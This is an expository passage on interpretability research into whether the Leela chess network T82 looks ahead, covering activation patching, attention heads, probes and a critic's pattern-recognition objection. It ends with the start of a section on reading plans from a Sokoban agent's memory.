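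The same pattern appears in the average over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88, with an error of 0.04. A drop of that size would take a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that remain after excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. These maxima average 0.55, which would take a probability of 50% to 37%.

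This comparison is demanding because it picks the best of 61 squares after the fact, while the third move's square is fixed in advance. Jenner told Filan he therefore thinks it unlikely that these squares just happen to matter for heuristic reasons. But the result doesn't show whether T82 calculates the combination or remembers it.

The effect also varies a lot around the average. Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they occur, often lowering the best move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering. His team inspected some of these by hand and found explanations for many of them. He conceded that these explanations perhaps shouldn't convince readers, and called the inconsistency one of the big reasons for scepticism.

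Jenner and colleagues can't fully explain why the squares of the second move matter so much less. They suggest that Black's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Another possibility is that damaging the representation of Black's best reply doesn't lower T82's evaluation of White's first move. For instance, if T82 no longer represented the pawn capture, it might still rate knight to g6 just as highly. Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team never tested this in an experiment. They also don't know why T82 stores so much more about a move on its target square than on its source square.

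For the conference version, the researchers repeated the interventions with the value head, measuring the log-odds of a win instead of the log-odds of the correct move. The results were similar, as they had expected, because the two heads share layers. This makes the finding more robust, but it doesn't separate the influence of the one-step policy target from the influence of the game results.

### One weight in one attention head

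An attention head has to move the information on h4 for it to affect the score of knight to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, and the twelfth head in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of receiving and sending squares on the board. In L12H12, the weight for the first move's target receiving from the third move's target is often large, and in 29.8% of the puzzles it is the largest of the 4,096. In the knight puzzle, this weight determines how much g6 receives from h4. Jenner and colleagues describe such a transfer as moving information "backward in time", because it goes from a later move's square to an earlier move's square.

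To test this, they set that single weight to zero and left the rest of the network alone. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together lowered the log-odds much less. T82 computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position (360 × 4,096), yet removing one of them can change the move it chooses.

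L12H12's location also fits the patching results. The third move's target square is most important around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target square becomes most important after layer 12. Information would therefore have to move from the third move's target square to the first's around layer 12, where this head is.

Still, the effect exceeds 1.5 in only a minority of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues say that other heads might also carry information from later moves to earlier ones. If so, cutting one connection would understate how much T82 relies on such transfers, much as backup heads in language models can hide a component's importance. Alternatively, T82 may choose the first move in many of these puzzles without such a transfer, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

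### What a rook would do on h4

A network that calculates should both carry information back from h4 and work out what the rook achieves once it gets there. Jenner and colleagues looked for this second step in what they call *piece-movement heads*, whose attention patterns resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a rook head, for example, a square exchanges information mainly with the squares that a rook could reach from it.

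*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* identifies 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, based on attention patterns in random positions. These heads are spread fairly evenly through Leela's T82 network. The paper leaves out the other pieces because its puzzles contain few suitable king moves, pawns capture differently from how they advance, and T82 seems to handle queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads.

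The experiment cuts the flow of information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the third move. For the knight puzzle, this would mean setting to zero the weights in all 29 rook heads that carry information from h4 to any other square except d4, where the rook now stands. Because h4 can still send information to d4, T82 should still be able to represent the move from d4 to h4, but not how a rook on h4 would affect the rest of the board, including the check to the king.

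The knight puzzle only illustrates the procedure, because its line ends with the third move. In the experiment, the researchers used puzzles with longer principal variations, where the third move still has consequences to work out.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. As controls, the researchers made the same cut in the heads for other types of piece and, separately, cut the flow out of a random square. Neither had much effect.

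The control with other pieces shows that T82's choice depends specifically on information that leaves h4 along a rook's lines, although there is no rook on h4 in the position T82 receives. This would be expected if the network computed the effects of a rook that has yet to arrive. The control with a random square is less informative, because most squares have little to do with the combination. A harder test would use another square that matters in the current position but where no piece is about to land.

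Jenner and colleagues expect these heads to also do many simpler jobs unrelated to look-ahead. They think that other heads, which don't specialise in one piece, are probably involved in look-ahead too.

### Reading the third move from the activations

A probe can test more directly than these interventions whether the third move can be predicted from the activations. The team first considered probing for the whole future board, but Jenner found this hard to set up because a linear probe's result depends on how one encodes the board as numbers, and because there may be several plausible future boards. The researchers instead predicted only the squares of the third move, using a probe whose form they copied from L12H12.

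The probe scores a pair of squares in the way that an attention head compares a query with a key:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y [ (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) ]

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y after a given layer, and U and V are learned matrices that each compress such a list to 32 numbers. The published formula also adds a learned constant, which cancels out because it is the same for every square. The probe is called *bilinear* because its score is linear in each of the two squares' activations.

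In the knight puzzle, the probe works like this:

1. It takes g6 as the first move's target, which anyone can read from T82's output.
2. It multiplies the activations on g6 by V, which gives 32 numbers.
3. For each of the 64 squares, it multiplies the activations by U and takes the product with the numbers from g6.
4. The softmax turns the 64 products into probabilities. The probe is right if h4 gets the highest one.

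A second probe has the same form but its own matrices. It uses the activations on the predicted target square to predict the square the piece moves from, which in this case is d4.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the remaining 30%. Accuracy for the third move's target square mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same probes trained on a copy of T82 with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe isn't calculating the move from scratch. It also has only about 49,000 parameters in U and V together.

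The 92% accuracy is partly due to the choice of puzzles, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. Every puzzle has one best line and T82 finds it, which makes such high accuracy possible. A quiet position with several reasonable continuations might have no single third move to predict.

The probe may be detecting which squares are important rather than where a future move will land. The 92% is for the target square alone, and in a sharp puzzle that square is usually also the most important one on the board apart from g6. A probe that found the second most important square would therefore often give the right answer. The comparison with a random network doesn't rule this out, because that network represents neither kind of fact well. Ablating the piece-movement heads provides some evidence against it, since the effect depends on which piece will make the third move.

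### Mostly sacrifices

The filters changed the type of puzzle as well as the difficulty. In the knight puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square, because the pawn captures the knight on g6. The first two moves share a square in 47% of the original puzzles but 83% of the filtered ones. The filters kept about 4.4% of the puzzles with this feature and only about 0.8% of the rest. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices are especially hard for the weak network, so they pass the filters more often.

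When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, they found generally much stronger effects in the puzzles where the first two moves share a square. In the other 17%, the patching, piece-movement and probing results show the same pattern in a weaker form. The exception is L12H12, where zeroing the single weight from the third move's target to the first does less damage than zeroing the other 4,095 weights, the reverse of the main result. The researchers point out that this compares one weight with thousands, but the main result rests on the same comparison, so the imbalance is no reason to discount the reversal. They suggest that L12H12 may do something different in these puzzles, and note that it also matters much less there.

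The sacrifices are also ambiguous. In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there, so when L12H12 moves information from h4 to g6, it could be connecting the rook's move with Black's capture rather than with White's first move. To check this, Jenner and colleagues took the puzzles in which the two squares differ and cut the connection from the third move's target to the second's. This had an even smaller effect than cutting the connection to the first move's target. They conclude that the first move's square is probably the one that matters throughout. This seems likely, since T82 has to get the information to that square to use it. But L12H12 does the least in these puzzles, so the test is weak evidence of what the head does in a sacrifice.

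Jenner and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference between the groups. Sacrifices may be inherently "more interesting" for Leela, or some of the components they identified may specialise in sacrifices. If the second is right, L12H12 is part of a mechanism for sacrifices, and the evidence for look-ahead in other tactical positions must come from the patching, the piece-movement heads and the probe.

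It is even less certain how much T82 looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner reports, without giving figures, that the mechanisms are much less prevalent in random positions. He adds that a lot of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in such positions, which add up over a game. When Filan asked whether look-ahead is absent there or just hard to find, Jenner guessed that some of it is always happening, because it is probably hard for a network to switch off a circuit completely. On this view, simple heuristics are often enough to determine the move, and in those cases ablating the look-ahead changes nothing. This is plausible, but it would make look-ahead in ordinary positions very hard to detect with these methods, which all depend on a change in the output or on a known future move.

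### One line and no algorithm

The experiments trace information once it is on h4, but they don't show how T82 picks h4 out of 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues list the lack of a precise account of the mechanism as their first limitation, and say that such an account would also be further evidence for look-ahead. Jenner had assumed that finding signs of search and understanding the network would go together. He was surprised by how easy it was to find decent evidence of look-ahead while learning little about the algorithm. The team also changed its description of the findings, from "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint to "clear evidence" in the conference version. The second description is more accurate, because the case consists of several effects that are hard to explain without look-ahead, and someone may still find another explanation.

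The experiments also followed only the best line. Jenner strongly suspects that T82 sometimes compares several lines, but he also describes how a network could manage without doing so. It could evaluate one promising line and, if that turned out badly, fall back on a move that looks safe. For example, it could evaluate the knight sacrifice, reject it because a piece on h6 stops the mate, and play a quiet move without evaluating what follows.

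The team tried one unpublished experiment on this. Jenner told Filan that they set up a few positions in which either of two first moves starts a mating sequence. When they intervened on one of the moves, T82's evaluation of the position stayed high. When they intervened on both, it dropped by more than the two separate effects combined, as if the network now found no mate. An evaluation based on the better of two lines should behave this way. However, the experiment covered only a handful of positions, because the team had no easy way to find more, and it measured T82's evaluation, not its choice of move. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) has since studied the question more systematically, and reports that Leela's policy network considers several possible sequences and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

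## How far Leela looks ahead, and whether it calculates or recognises patterns

In the knight sacrifice on g6, T82 only has to look as far as the third move. Diogo Cruz tested how much further ahead the same fine-tuned network looks. The seven moves reported in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* are half-moves, counted from the one T82 is choosing. The seventh is therefore the player's own fourth move, which a chess player would call three moves ahead, and the signal for it is weak.

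However far ahead T82 seems to look, it could be recognising a familiar pattern several moves long without calculating anything. A critic of Jenner and colleagues has argued for this reading, and Cruz's results partly support it and partly count against it.

### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

Jenner and colleagues noticed that T82 behaves differently when the first two moves land on the same square. In longer lines, moves can share squares in many more ways, so Cruz gives every puzzle a label with one digit per move. The first move's target square is 1, and each new square gets the next unused number. In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6 (1), the pawn captures it there (1) and the rook lands on h4 (2), so the label is 112. A puzzle whose first three moves land on three different squares is a 123.

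Suppose Black could capture the rook on h4 and White then won by moving the queen to a new square. The label would be 11223, which describes two sacrifices in a row.

The labels ignore the pieces' starting squares. Cruz checked this choice by splitting the 112 puzzles by starting square, and the patching results hardly changed. The analysis covers only types with at least 50 puzzles.

Three patterns matter for what follows. Each describes a move by the player, the opponent's reply and the player's next move:

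- **AAC:** the opponent's reply lands where the player just moved, and the player continues on another square. The knight puzzle has this form.
- **ABC:** the three moves land on three different squares.
- **ACC:** the player's next move lands where the opponent just moved, so it captures the piece that has just arrived.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz repeated the patching experiment on longer lines. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's target square noticeably lowers the log-odds of the correct first move. The size of the effect depends heavily on the type, and the last three digits of the label predict it fairly well:

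| Square patched | Weakest effect (ACC) | ABC | AAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third move | 122 | 123 | 112 (strongest) |
| Fifth move | 11233 | 11234 | 11223 (strongest) |
| Seventh move | 1123344 | 1123345 | 1123334 (about equal to ABC) |

For the seventh move, the effect is small in most types, and the order holds only among puzzles whose lines begin the same way.

Probes give similar results. In puzzles of type 1123456, their accuracy falls from the third move to the fifth and again to the seventh. For the seventh move, a probe is only slightly more accurate than the same probe on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that this move is probably near the limit of T82's look-ahead. Accuracy rises through the network but drops sharply at the last layer, perhaps because the output heads need information about the present move and little about later ones.

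In 12345 puzzles, probes predict the squares of both sides' moves with high accuracy, usually best after layer 13. They predict the fourth move, made by the opponent, less accurately than the fifth, made by the player. Yet patching the square of a distinct second or fourth move has no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. T82 seems to contain information about the opponent's replies that either doesn't directly affect its choice of move or affects it in a way that patching one square cannot reveal.

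The selection of puzzles may make T82's look-ahead seem shorter than it is. Cruz had to loosen the filters to get about 2,200 puzzles for the seven-move set. The weak network can now give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer has to give Black's first reply a high probability. T82 must give at least 50% to each of the first three moves in the line, but the published conditions set no such requirement for the fifth or seventh. T82 may therefore favour a different continuation in some of these puzzles, and a correct reading of that line would count as an error because the probe is trained on the official solution.

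### Different heads for different patterns

L12H12, the head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first's, turns out to be a specialist. Cruz patched every attention head in each type of puzzle, with these results:

| Puzzle type | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|
| 112 | L12H12 |
| 111 | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122, 123 | No head stands out |
| 11223, 11233 | L12H12, then L13H3 |
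| 11234 | L12H12, L13H3 and L12H17 |
| 11222, 12223 | L12H17, and hardly L12H12 |
| 11111, 11112 | L11H10 and L11H13, somewhat |
| 12233, 12234 | No head stands out |

The largest effect in any three-move puzzle type is a log-odds reduction of 0.73, for L12H12 in type 112 puzzles, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 33%. L11H10 and L11H13 are harder to interpret, because cutting their connections between the squares of the line did little damage.

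Some puzzle types, such as 123, have no leading head. Patching the third move's square in type 123 puzzles still has an effect, so T82 may spread the transfer over many heads or use components that nobody has identified. Either way, the explanation that one head carries information about the rook move back to the knight move applies only to some patterns.

L12H12 contributes more in puzzles that end in checkmate, and L12H17 contributes more in those that don't. A hand-written search routine would probably not have separate mechanisms for mates and other wins, so this looks more like a collection of specialised mechanisms that the network learned.

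A single specialised attention head can work at several depths. In puzzles of type 11223, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. In a few seven-move types, it also carries a little information from the seventh move's square to the first's. When a line contains the AAC pattern twice, the later occurrence usually takes precedence.

L12H12 and L13H3 may together carry information from the fifth move's square to the first's in two steps. L12H12 can't pass information from the fifth move's square to the third's and then send it on to the first's, because a head reads only what earlier layers have written. But L13H3 is one layer later, and in 11223 puzzles it seems to carry information from the third move's square to the first's. This is a guess based on where the heads sit and what each does alone, and confirming it would take an experiment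 on both heads at once.

The pattern also has exceptions. A 12334 puzzle ends in AAC, so L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth move, but it mostly carries information from the third. Cruz writes that in 12344 puzzles the head "seems to be doing something else entirely".

### Two good first moves

The results so far cover only the best line, so they leave open whether T82 searches. To find out, Cruz ran a proper experiment based on Jenner's informal test on positions with two ways to win. Cruz filtered 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles to find 609 suitable ones.

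In these positions, T82 gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, it gives at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one follow-up. One of the two lines is the puzzle's solution. The two first moves have different target squares, and so do the two third moves, so there are four squares to patch, two for each line. Cruz left out solutions that end in checkmate, since T82 seems to treat those differently, and chose altered positions that make both first moves worse.

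If the two lines are A and B, patching the square of B's first move consistently makes T82 more likely to play A's first move, as expected. More surprisingly, patching the square of B's third move often has the same effect, and patching the square of A's third move often makes B's first move more likely.

T82's probabilities must sum to one, so A's probability can rise just because B's score falls. Suppose (the figures are invented) that T82 gives 45% to each of the two first moves and 10% to everything else. If patching B's third move lowers the score of B's first move by one unit and leaves the other scores unchanged, B falls to about 23% and A rises to about 63%. A's gain therefore does not require any component that weighs the two lines against each other. It does show that the score of B's first move depended on information stored at B's third move.

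Still, that is more than Jenner and colleagues had shown. If the third moves matter because T82 represents them, then T82 looks ahead along both lines in the same pass, uses each continuation to help score its first move, and compares the scores in the final softmax. This barely meets the definition of search, because there are only two lines, each three half-moves long, and the experiment gives no evidence that T82 compares different replies by Black. L12H12 also seems to handle the two lines largely independently.

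Cruz reports detailed patching results for only four types of puzzle, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples, so the evidence is more limited than a reader might assume from the figure of 609. In about half to two thirds of the positions, T82 already noticeably favoured one of the moves, which may explain why some effects are small.

### The objection from multi-move patterns

None of these experiments shows how T82 obtained the information on the squares that affect its choice. A critic raised this point in the comments on Jenner and colleagues' online post about their findings, and used the knight sacrifice to explain it.

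According to the critic, a network first learns a crude pattern, for example that knight to g6 is often right when the black king stands on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook is ready to move to the h-file. Sometimes the network picks the knight move when the combination fails, and training corrects it. It learns that the move is bad when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. After enough corrections, the network has a *multi-move pattern*, a detailed list of the conditions under which the combination works.

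Such a network would need a lot of information about h4. Damage to the activations there would spoil its choice of move, just as patching spoils T82's. The critic therefore thinks these methods can't distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition even in principle, because both need the same information in the same place. The objection also applies to Cruz's two-line experiment, since two stored patterns could compete for the first move in the same way.

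The objection fits least well with the earlier experiment by Jenner and colleagues, who cut the information leaving the third move's square only along the lines on which the piece that will land there can move. A list of conditions about h4 could include "a rook here would attack the king", but that condition describes the consequence of a move that nobody has played, and a list that includes it is hard to distinguish from look-ahead.

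Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between recognising and calculating. A network could learn the combination only for these exact squares, or also for its mirror image, or for any piece that captures on g6. It could learn that a bishop on h6 blocks a rook on h4, that bishops can block rook mates along any line, or that the same trick saves a trapped queen. If it kept generalising in this way, he said, it would end up with something very like an algorithm. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and pointed to the attention heads as mechanisms that apply to a broad range of positions.

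The critic claimed only that part of this range is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce everything Jenner and colleagues observed, without insisting on a sharp boundary. To the critic, look-ahead means going through the moves to see where they lead, which should work even for a mating combination that is new to the network.

The disagreement is partly about what "look-ahead" means, since a network that only recalls the combination can still look ahead in the minimal sense. But it is also partly empirical, because the critic's version implies a prediction about unfamiliar positions that the minimal definition doesn't.

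### A test on composed problems

On 13 September 2024, the critic published a test of that prediction. The test uses composed problems, which chess enthusiasts invent for their beauty and difficulty, and which often look nothing like positions from games. The critic took 193,704 of them from the website of a German association for chess composition, and had 54,424 left after removing those with unusual rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish.

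Most of these were still unsuitable, because White often has an overwhelming advantage and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela isn't trained to do. The critic therefore kept the 1,895 problems in which only one first move wins. Of these, 1,274 are forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

The test compared the network's choice of move with its estimate of who is winning. If Leela picks the right first move because it has found the mate, its value head should also give White a nearly certain win, but the value head may not show that White is winning if Leela picks the move by recognising a pattern.

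Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, whereas a human or a search program would find the deeper ones harder. On the mates it solved, its predicted probability of a win averaged around 40% at every depth, compared with an average of around 30% on those it failed. When White was far enough behind in material, the average fell to about zero even on problems Leela solved, though a player who has seen a forced mate can ignore the material.

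The small gap between 40% and 30% is the most informative of these results. If finding the mate would push the prediction to 100%, and the solved problems are otherwise like the unsolved ones, a rise from 30% to 40% would mean that Leela had found the mate in about one solved problem in seven. This is only a rough calculation, since the solved problems may differ in other ways, but it suggests that Leela chose many of the right moves without finding the mate.

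The result about depth is weaker evidence against look-ahead than it seems. Problem composers count only White's moves, so a mate in four takes seven half-moves, where Cruz's signal almost disappears, and a mate in eight takes fifteen. Nobody claims that Leela looks that far ahead, so its success on very long mates isn't evidence against look-ahead over three or five half-moves. The critic also suggested another reason for the trend, that composers of short problems have to put all the surprise into the first move. If so, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of surprise.

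Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. In many of them, Leela may find the first move partly by luck, because it happens to look natural, without understanding the position at all. The test also lacked his team's weak-network filter, so it mixed lucky guesses with moves that Leela chose because it found the hidden tactic.

The critic had considered this filter but expected the opposite objection, that the test selected problems that are hard for small transformers and then found that they are hard for larger ones too. That objection seems misplaced here, because the test concerns the problems that Leela *solves*. Among those, the filter would remove exactly the cases in which the right move is little evidence of how Leela found it.

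A low win probability is imperfect evidence that the network computed nothing about the mate, because the policy and value heads can disagree about the same tactic. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined puzzles in which T82 finds the winning move in its middle layers but plays another. In 97.0% of them, the value head rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move T82 chose, although its task was easier because it received the position after the move.

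By the end of the exchange, Jenner had conceded that look-ahead quite plausibly accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic accepted that the results also fit a mixture, in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps, but still held that the test rules out a substantial role for deliberate calculation. Jenner objected to "ruling out". That objection seems right, because the test covers a narrow and strange set of positions. A network might calculate in positions from games but guess when a composer has arranged the pieces to mislead it.

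### One pattern at several depths

Cruz's work on L12H12 makes it harder to treat calculation and pattern recognition as rival accounts. The head responds to AAC whether it occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This is a pattern in the critic's sense, since it depends on the geometry of the squares. But if T82 stored each combination as a separate unit, the same head would not have to handle the third move of one combination and the fifth move of another. Applying the same step again further along the line is part of what people usually mean by calculation.

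Cruz takes this reuse as a sign of general mechanisms, but acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether T82 plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. The caution is justified, because the architecture explains part of the reuse. An attention head applies the same weights to every pair of squares and has no separate input for the move number, so a head that responds to the third move's square will also respond to a later move's square, such as the fifth's, if the activations there are similar. Earlier layers produce that similarity. T82 calculates if those layers mark the fifth move's square by working through the moves before it, and recognises patterns if they mark it because the pieces stand in a familiar arrangement. No one has yet traced how these layers mark the square.

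It seems most likely that T82 both calculates and recognises patterns. It could recall short patterns, such as a sacrifice, a capture and a follow-up, and join two of them in a combination that may be new to it, which would let it reach the fifth move. If so, the useful question is how unfamiliar a combination can be before T82 fails.

One small observation suggests that it can fail early. Cruz looked for "112" puzzles in which two different first moves both lead to mate in two, found none in the Lichess collection, and composed a few by hand. T82 didn't always choose a mating move, even in fairly simple positions. In one failure, the attention head L12H12 still linked mainly the right squares, but weakly. When Cruz changed the position to make T82's preferred rook moves less attractive, T82 preferred the mating moves and the head's response became much stronger. A reliable procedure for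 finding mates in two shouldn't be so sensitive to how attractive other moves are. However, these are only a few positions, and T82 may have found the mate and then preferred another move, as it does in other puzzles.

### Experiments that could separate the two

A network that calculates should play better than one that only recognises patterns when familiar patterns stop being useful. Researchers have tested this with chess transformers other than Leela. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings don't help. The 9-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues has a Lichess blitz rating of 2054 in ordinary chess, but reached 1539 in Chess960 against other programs.

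In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found a more mixed result with a 270-million-parameter network trained by behavioural cloning of Stockfish. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same (1550 and 1571). They suggest this is because human opponents can't rely on memorised openings in Chess960 either, while Stockfish searches as usual.

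They also tested Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black. This is weak evidence about whether it calculates, because it received only the position, with no sign that the aim had changed. Even a perfect calculator trained on ordinary chess would have pursued the wrong aim. Chess960 is a fairer test because the aim stays the same, but it mostly changes the opening, while the evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes from sharp positions.

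The critic proposed training Leela further on help-mates, problems in which Black cooperates with White to get mated. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly, because the moves are the same and only Black's choices differ, while stored patterns of attack and defence should be of little use. Jenner also expected Leela to learn help-mates faster than a network trained from scratch, but thought most of the advantage would come from something closer to pattern recognition. Faster learning alone would therefore not show that Leela calculates, and the critic agreed that the result would be hard to interpret. It would help to check afterwards whether L12H12 and its neighbouring heads have the same function in the new task.

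**Controlled training data.** This is the most promising approach, because it lets researchers know what a network has never seen. Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million of their roughly 528 million training positions. These were the positions that can only arise when a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on the missing kinds of position:

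| Positions | Legal moves | Agrees with Stockfish's best move | Finds the whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of familiar kinds | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary positions of familiar kinds | 100% | 56.3% | – |
| Ordinary positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Ordinary positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | – |
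| Invented boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

The network hardly lost any accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles, so it doesn't depend on having seen the exact set of pieces. In the few puzzles where it chose an illegal move, it tried to move a piece that was shielding its own king. Its accuracy dropped much more in ordinary positions. The simpler explanation is that a puzzle has one clearly best move, which may be easy to spot, and the researchers didn't use a weak network to remove easy puzzles. The larger drop would also make sense if the network handled forced lines by a more general method than quiet play.

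The removed positions also differ from what the critic proposed in the exchange with Jenner, which was to remove a *tactic*. A third queen only adds a piece to a familiar tactic, and a network that stores tactics as local patterns could recognise a fork or a pin regardless of how many queens are on the board. Under the critic's proposal, a network would learn both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but one mating pattern would be missing from the mate-prediction data. A network that looks ahead could play through the moves it knows and find the mate at the end, whereas one that relies on patterns should miss it because its training never linked that pattern to a mate. The critic expected a success rate at or near zero. Jenner expected success for a narrow pattern and was much less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. He added that success would be more likely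 if the two predictions shared most of the network, but that it would then be weaker evidence of look-ahead.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Researchers could use the knight sacrifice to design a version that avoids the problem of shared layers. They could train a network from scratch on data without any position in which a bishop can block a rook's mate, and then show it the sacrifice with a black bishop on d2. A network that relies on the stored pattern should still play knight to g6, while one that works through the line should find the reply bishop to h6 and reject the move. Researchers could then exclude more positions from the data in steps, from this one file to all rook mates and then to blocked mates of every kind, and record where the network starts to fail. Patching h4 and h6 at each step would show whether its successes depend on the squares of the future moves.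 The training is feasible, since Mészáros and colleagues trained a network more than twice the size of T82.

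## A Sokoban agent whose plans can be read and changed

Researchers have read a Sokoban agent's intended route from its activations, changed those activations, and seen the agent take a different route. With this method, they can check much more closely than in the chess work whether a network without a built-in planner forms, evaluates and acts on plans.

### Three updates before every action

The agent uses the DRC architecture of Guez and colleagues. The building block of this architecture is the ConvLSTM, a layer whose memory has the form of a grid, with 32 numbers for every square of the board. A DRC(D,N) agent stacks D of these layers and updates the whole stack N times before each action. Each update is a *tick*. In DRC(3,3), which was almost always the best version in their tests, one action takes these steps:

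1. An encoder turns the current picture of the board into a grid of numbers, which goes to all three layers.
2. The first layer updates its memory using this grid, its own previous output and the third layer's previous output.
3. The second layer does the same with the first layer's new output, and then the third layer with the second's.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more, with the same weights and the same picture.
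5. The third layer's final output and the encoded picture together determine the probability of each action and the estimate of the return.

In each update, a layer changes its memory c and computes its output h as follows:

c_new = f · c_old + i · u

h = o · tanh(c_new)

Here u is the proposed new content, and the "gates" f, i and o, each between 0 and 1, control how much old memory the layer keeps, how much new content it adds, and how much it passes on. The layer calculates all four for each square from that square and its eight neighbours. If f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the memory for a square hardly changes, so a layer could keep one part of a route while it works on another.

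Since each layer combines only neighbouring squares, information about where things are can travel at most three squares per tick, or nine per action. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, but the summary doesn't contain locations. Repeating the same local update would be a natural way to extend a route step by step, which the architecture allows but doesn't require.

### What the agent's behaviour suggested

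Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly because of how it works inside. On their companion site, they list three things a good planner should do: generalise to new situations, learn from limited data, and make good use of extra computing time.

DRC(3,3) did well on all three. After 20 million steps of training, it solved 80% of unseen levels, while none of the other networks solved more than 25%. After a billion steps, it solved 99%, while a ResNet (a deep network without memory) with about 26 times as many parameters solved 96%. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1), the smallest version. It also generalized better from a training set of only 10,000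 levels, solving 6.5% fewer unseen levels than training levels, compared with 33.5% fewer for DRC(1,1).

Guez and colleagues tested whether trained agents could use extra time by forcing them to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the agents got no new information, but their networks ran for more ticks. This raised their success rate on levels of medium difficulty by about 5%. An LSTM agent without a grid-shaped memory did not improve.

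The medium levels are somewhat biased towards this result. Guez and colleagues made them by keeping only levels that a DRC(1,1) agent failed ten times in a row with its memory wiped at every step. More ticks probably help on many of the levels that an agent with one tick and no memory fails.

All these results also have explanations that don't involve planning. A rule such as "don't push a box into a corner" works as well with seven boxes as with four. Extra ticks may help simply because information about distant walls takes time to reach the agent's square. The ResNet's 96% shows that a high score alone is weak evidence of how an agent solves the levels. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside a DRC agent to see whether it plans or relies on complex learned heuristics.

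### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on an 8×8 board. The agent receives a code for what each square contains, such as a wall or a box on a target, rather than a picture of the board. The trained agent solves 97.3% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty.

They expected a planning agent to store its plans square by square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares next to it. They defined two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels (up, down, left, right or never):

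- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

A board of nine squares shows how the labels work. Its rows are a, b and c from top to bottom, and its columns are 1, 2 and 3. The agent stands on b1, a box is on b2 and the target is c3. The shortest solution takes four moves. The agent moves right and pushes the box to b3, goes up to a2, right to a3, and then down, which pushes the box onto c3. At the start, the labels are:

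| Square | Agent next enters from | Next box leaves |
|---|---|---|
| b2 | the left | to the right |
| a2 | below | never |
| a3 | the left | never |
| b3 | above | downwards |
| The other five | never | never |

After the first move, both labels for b2 change to "never", because the agent won't return there and no box will leave it again.

The labels depend on what this agent later does. Another agent might first go round to a2, push the box down to c2, and then push it right from c1. This takes six moves and also solves the level, but the box leaves b2 downwards, and b3 gets the label "never". A researcher can therefore fill in the labels only after the episode has ended. If a probe can read them from the activations at the start, the activations contain a prediction of the agent's own behaviour.

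### Reading the labels from one square

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the agent's memory after the last tick of each step. The smallest probe reads only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and predicts which of five labels that square has, so it has 160 parameters. A larger version also reads the eight neighbouring squares. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same probes on the raw board.

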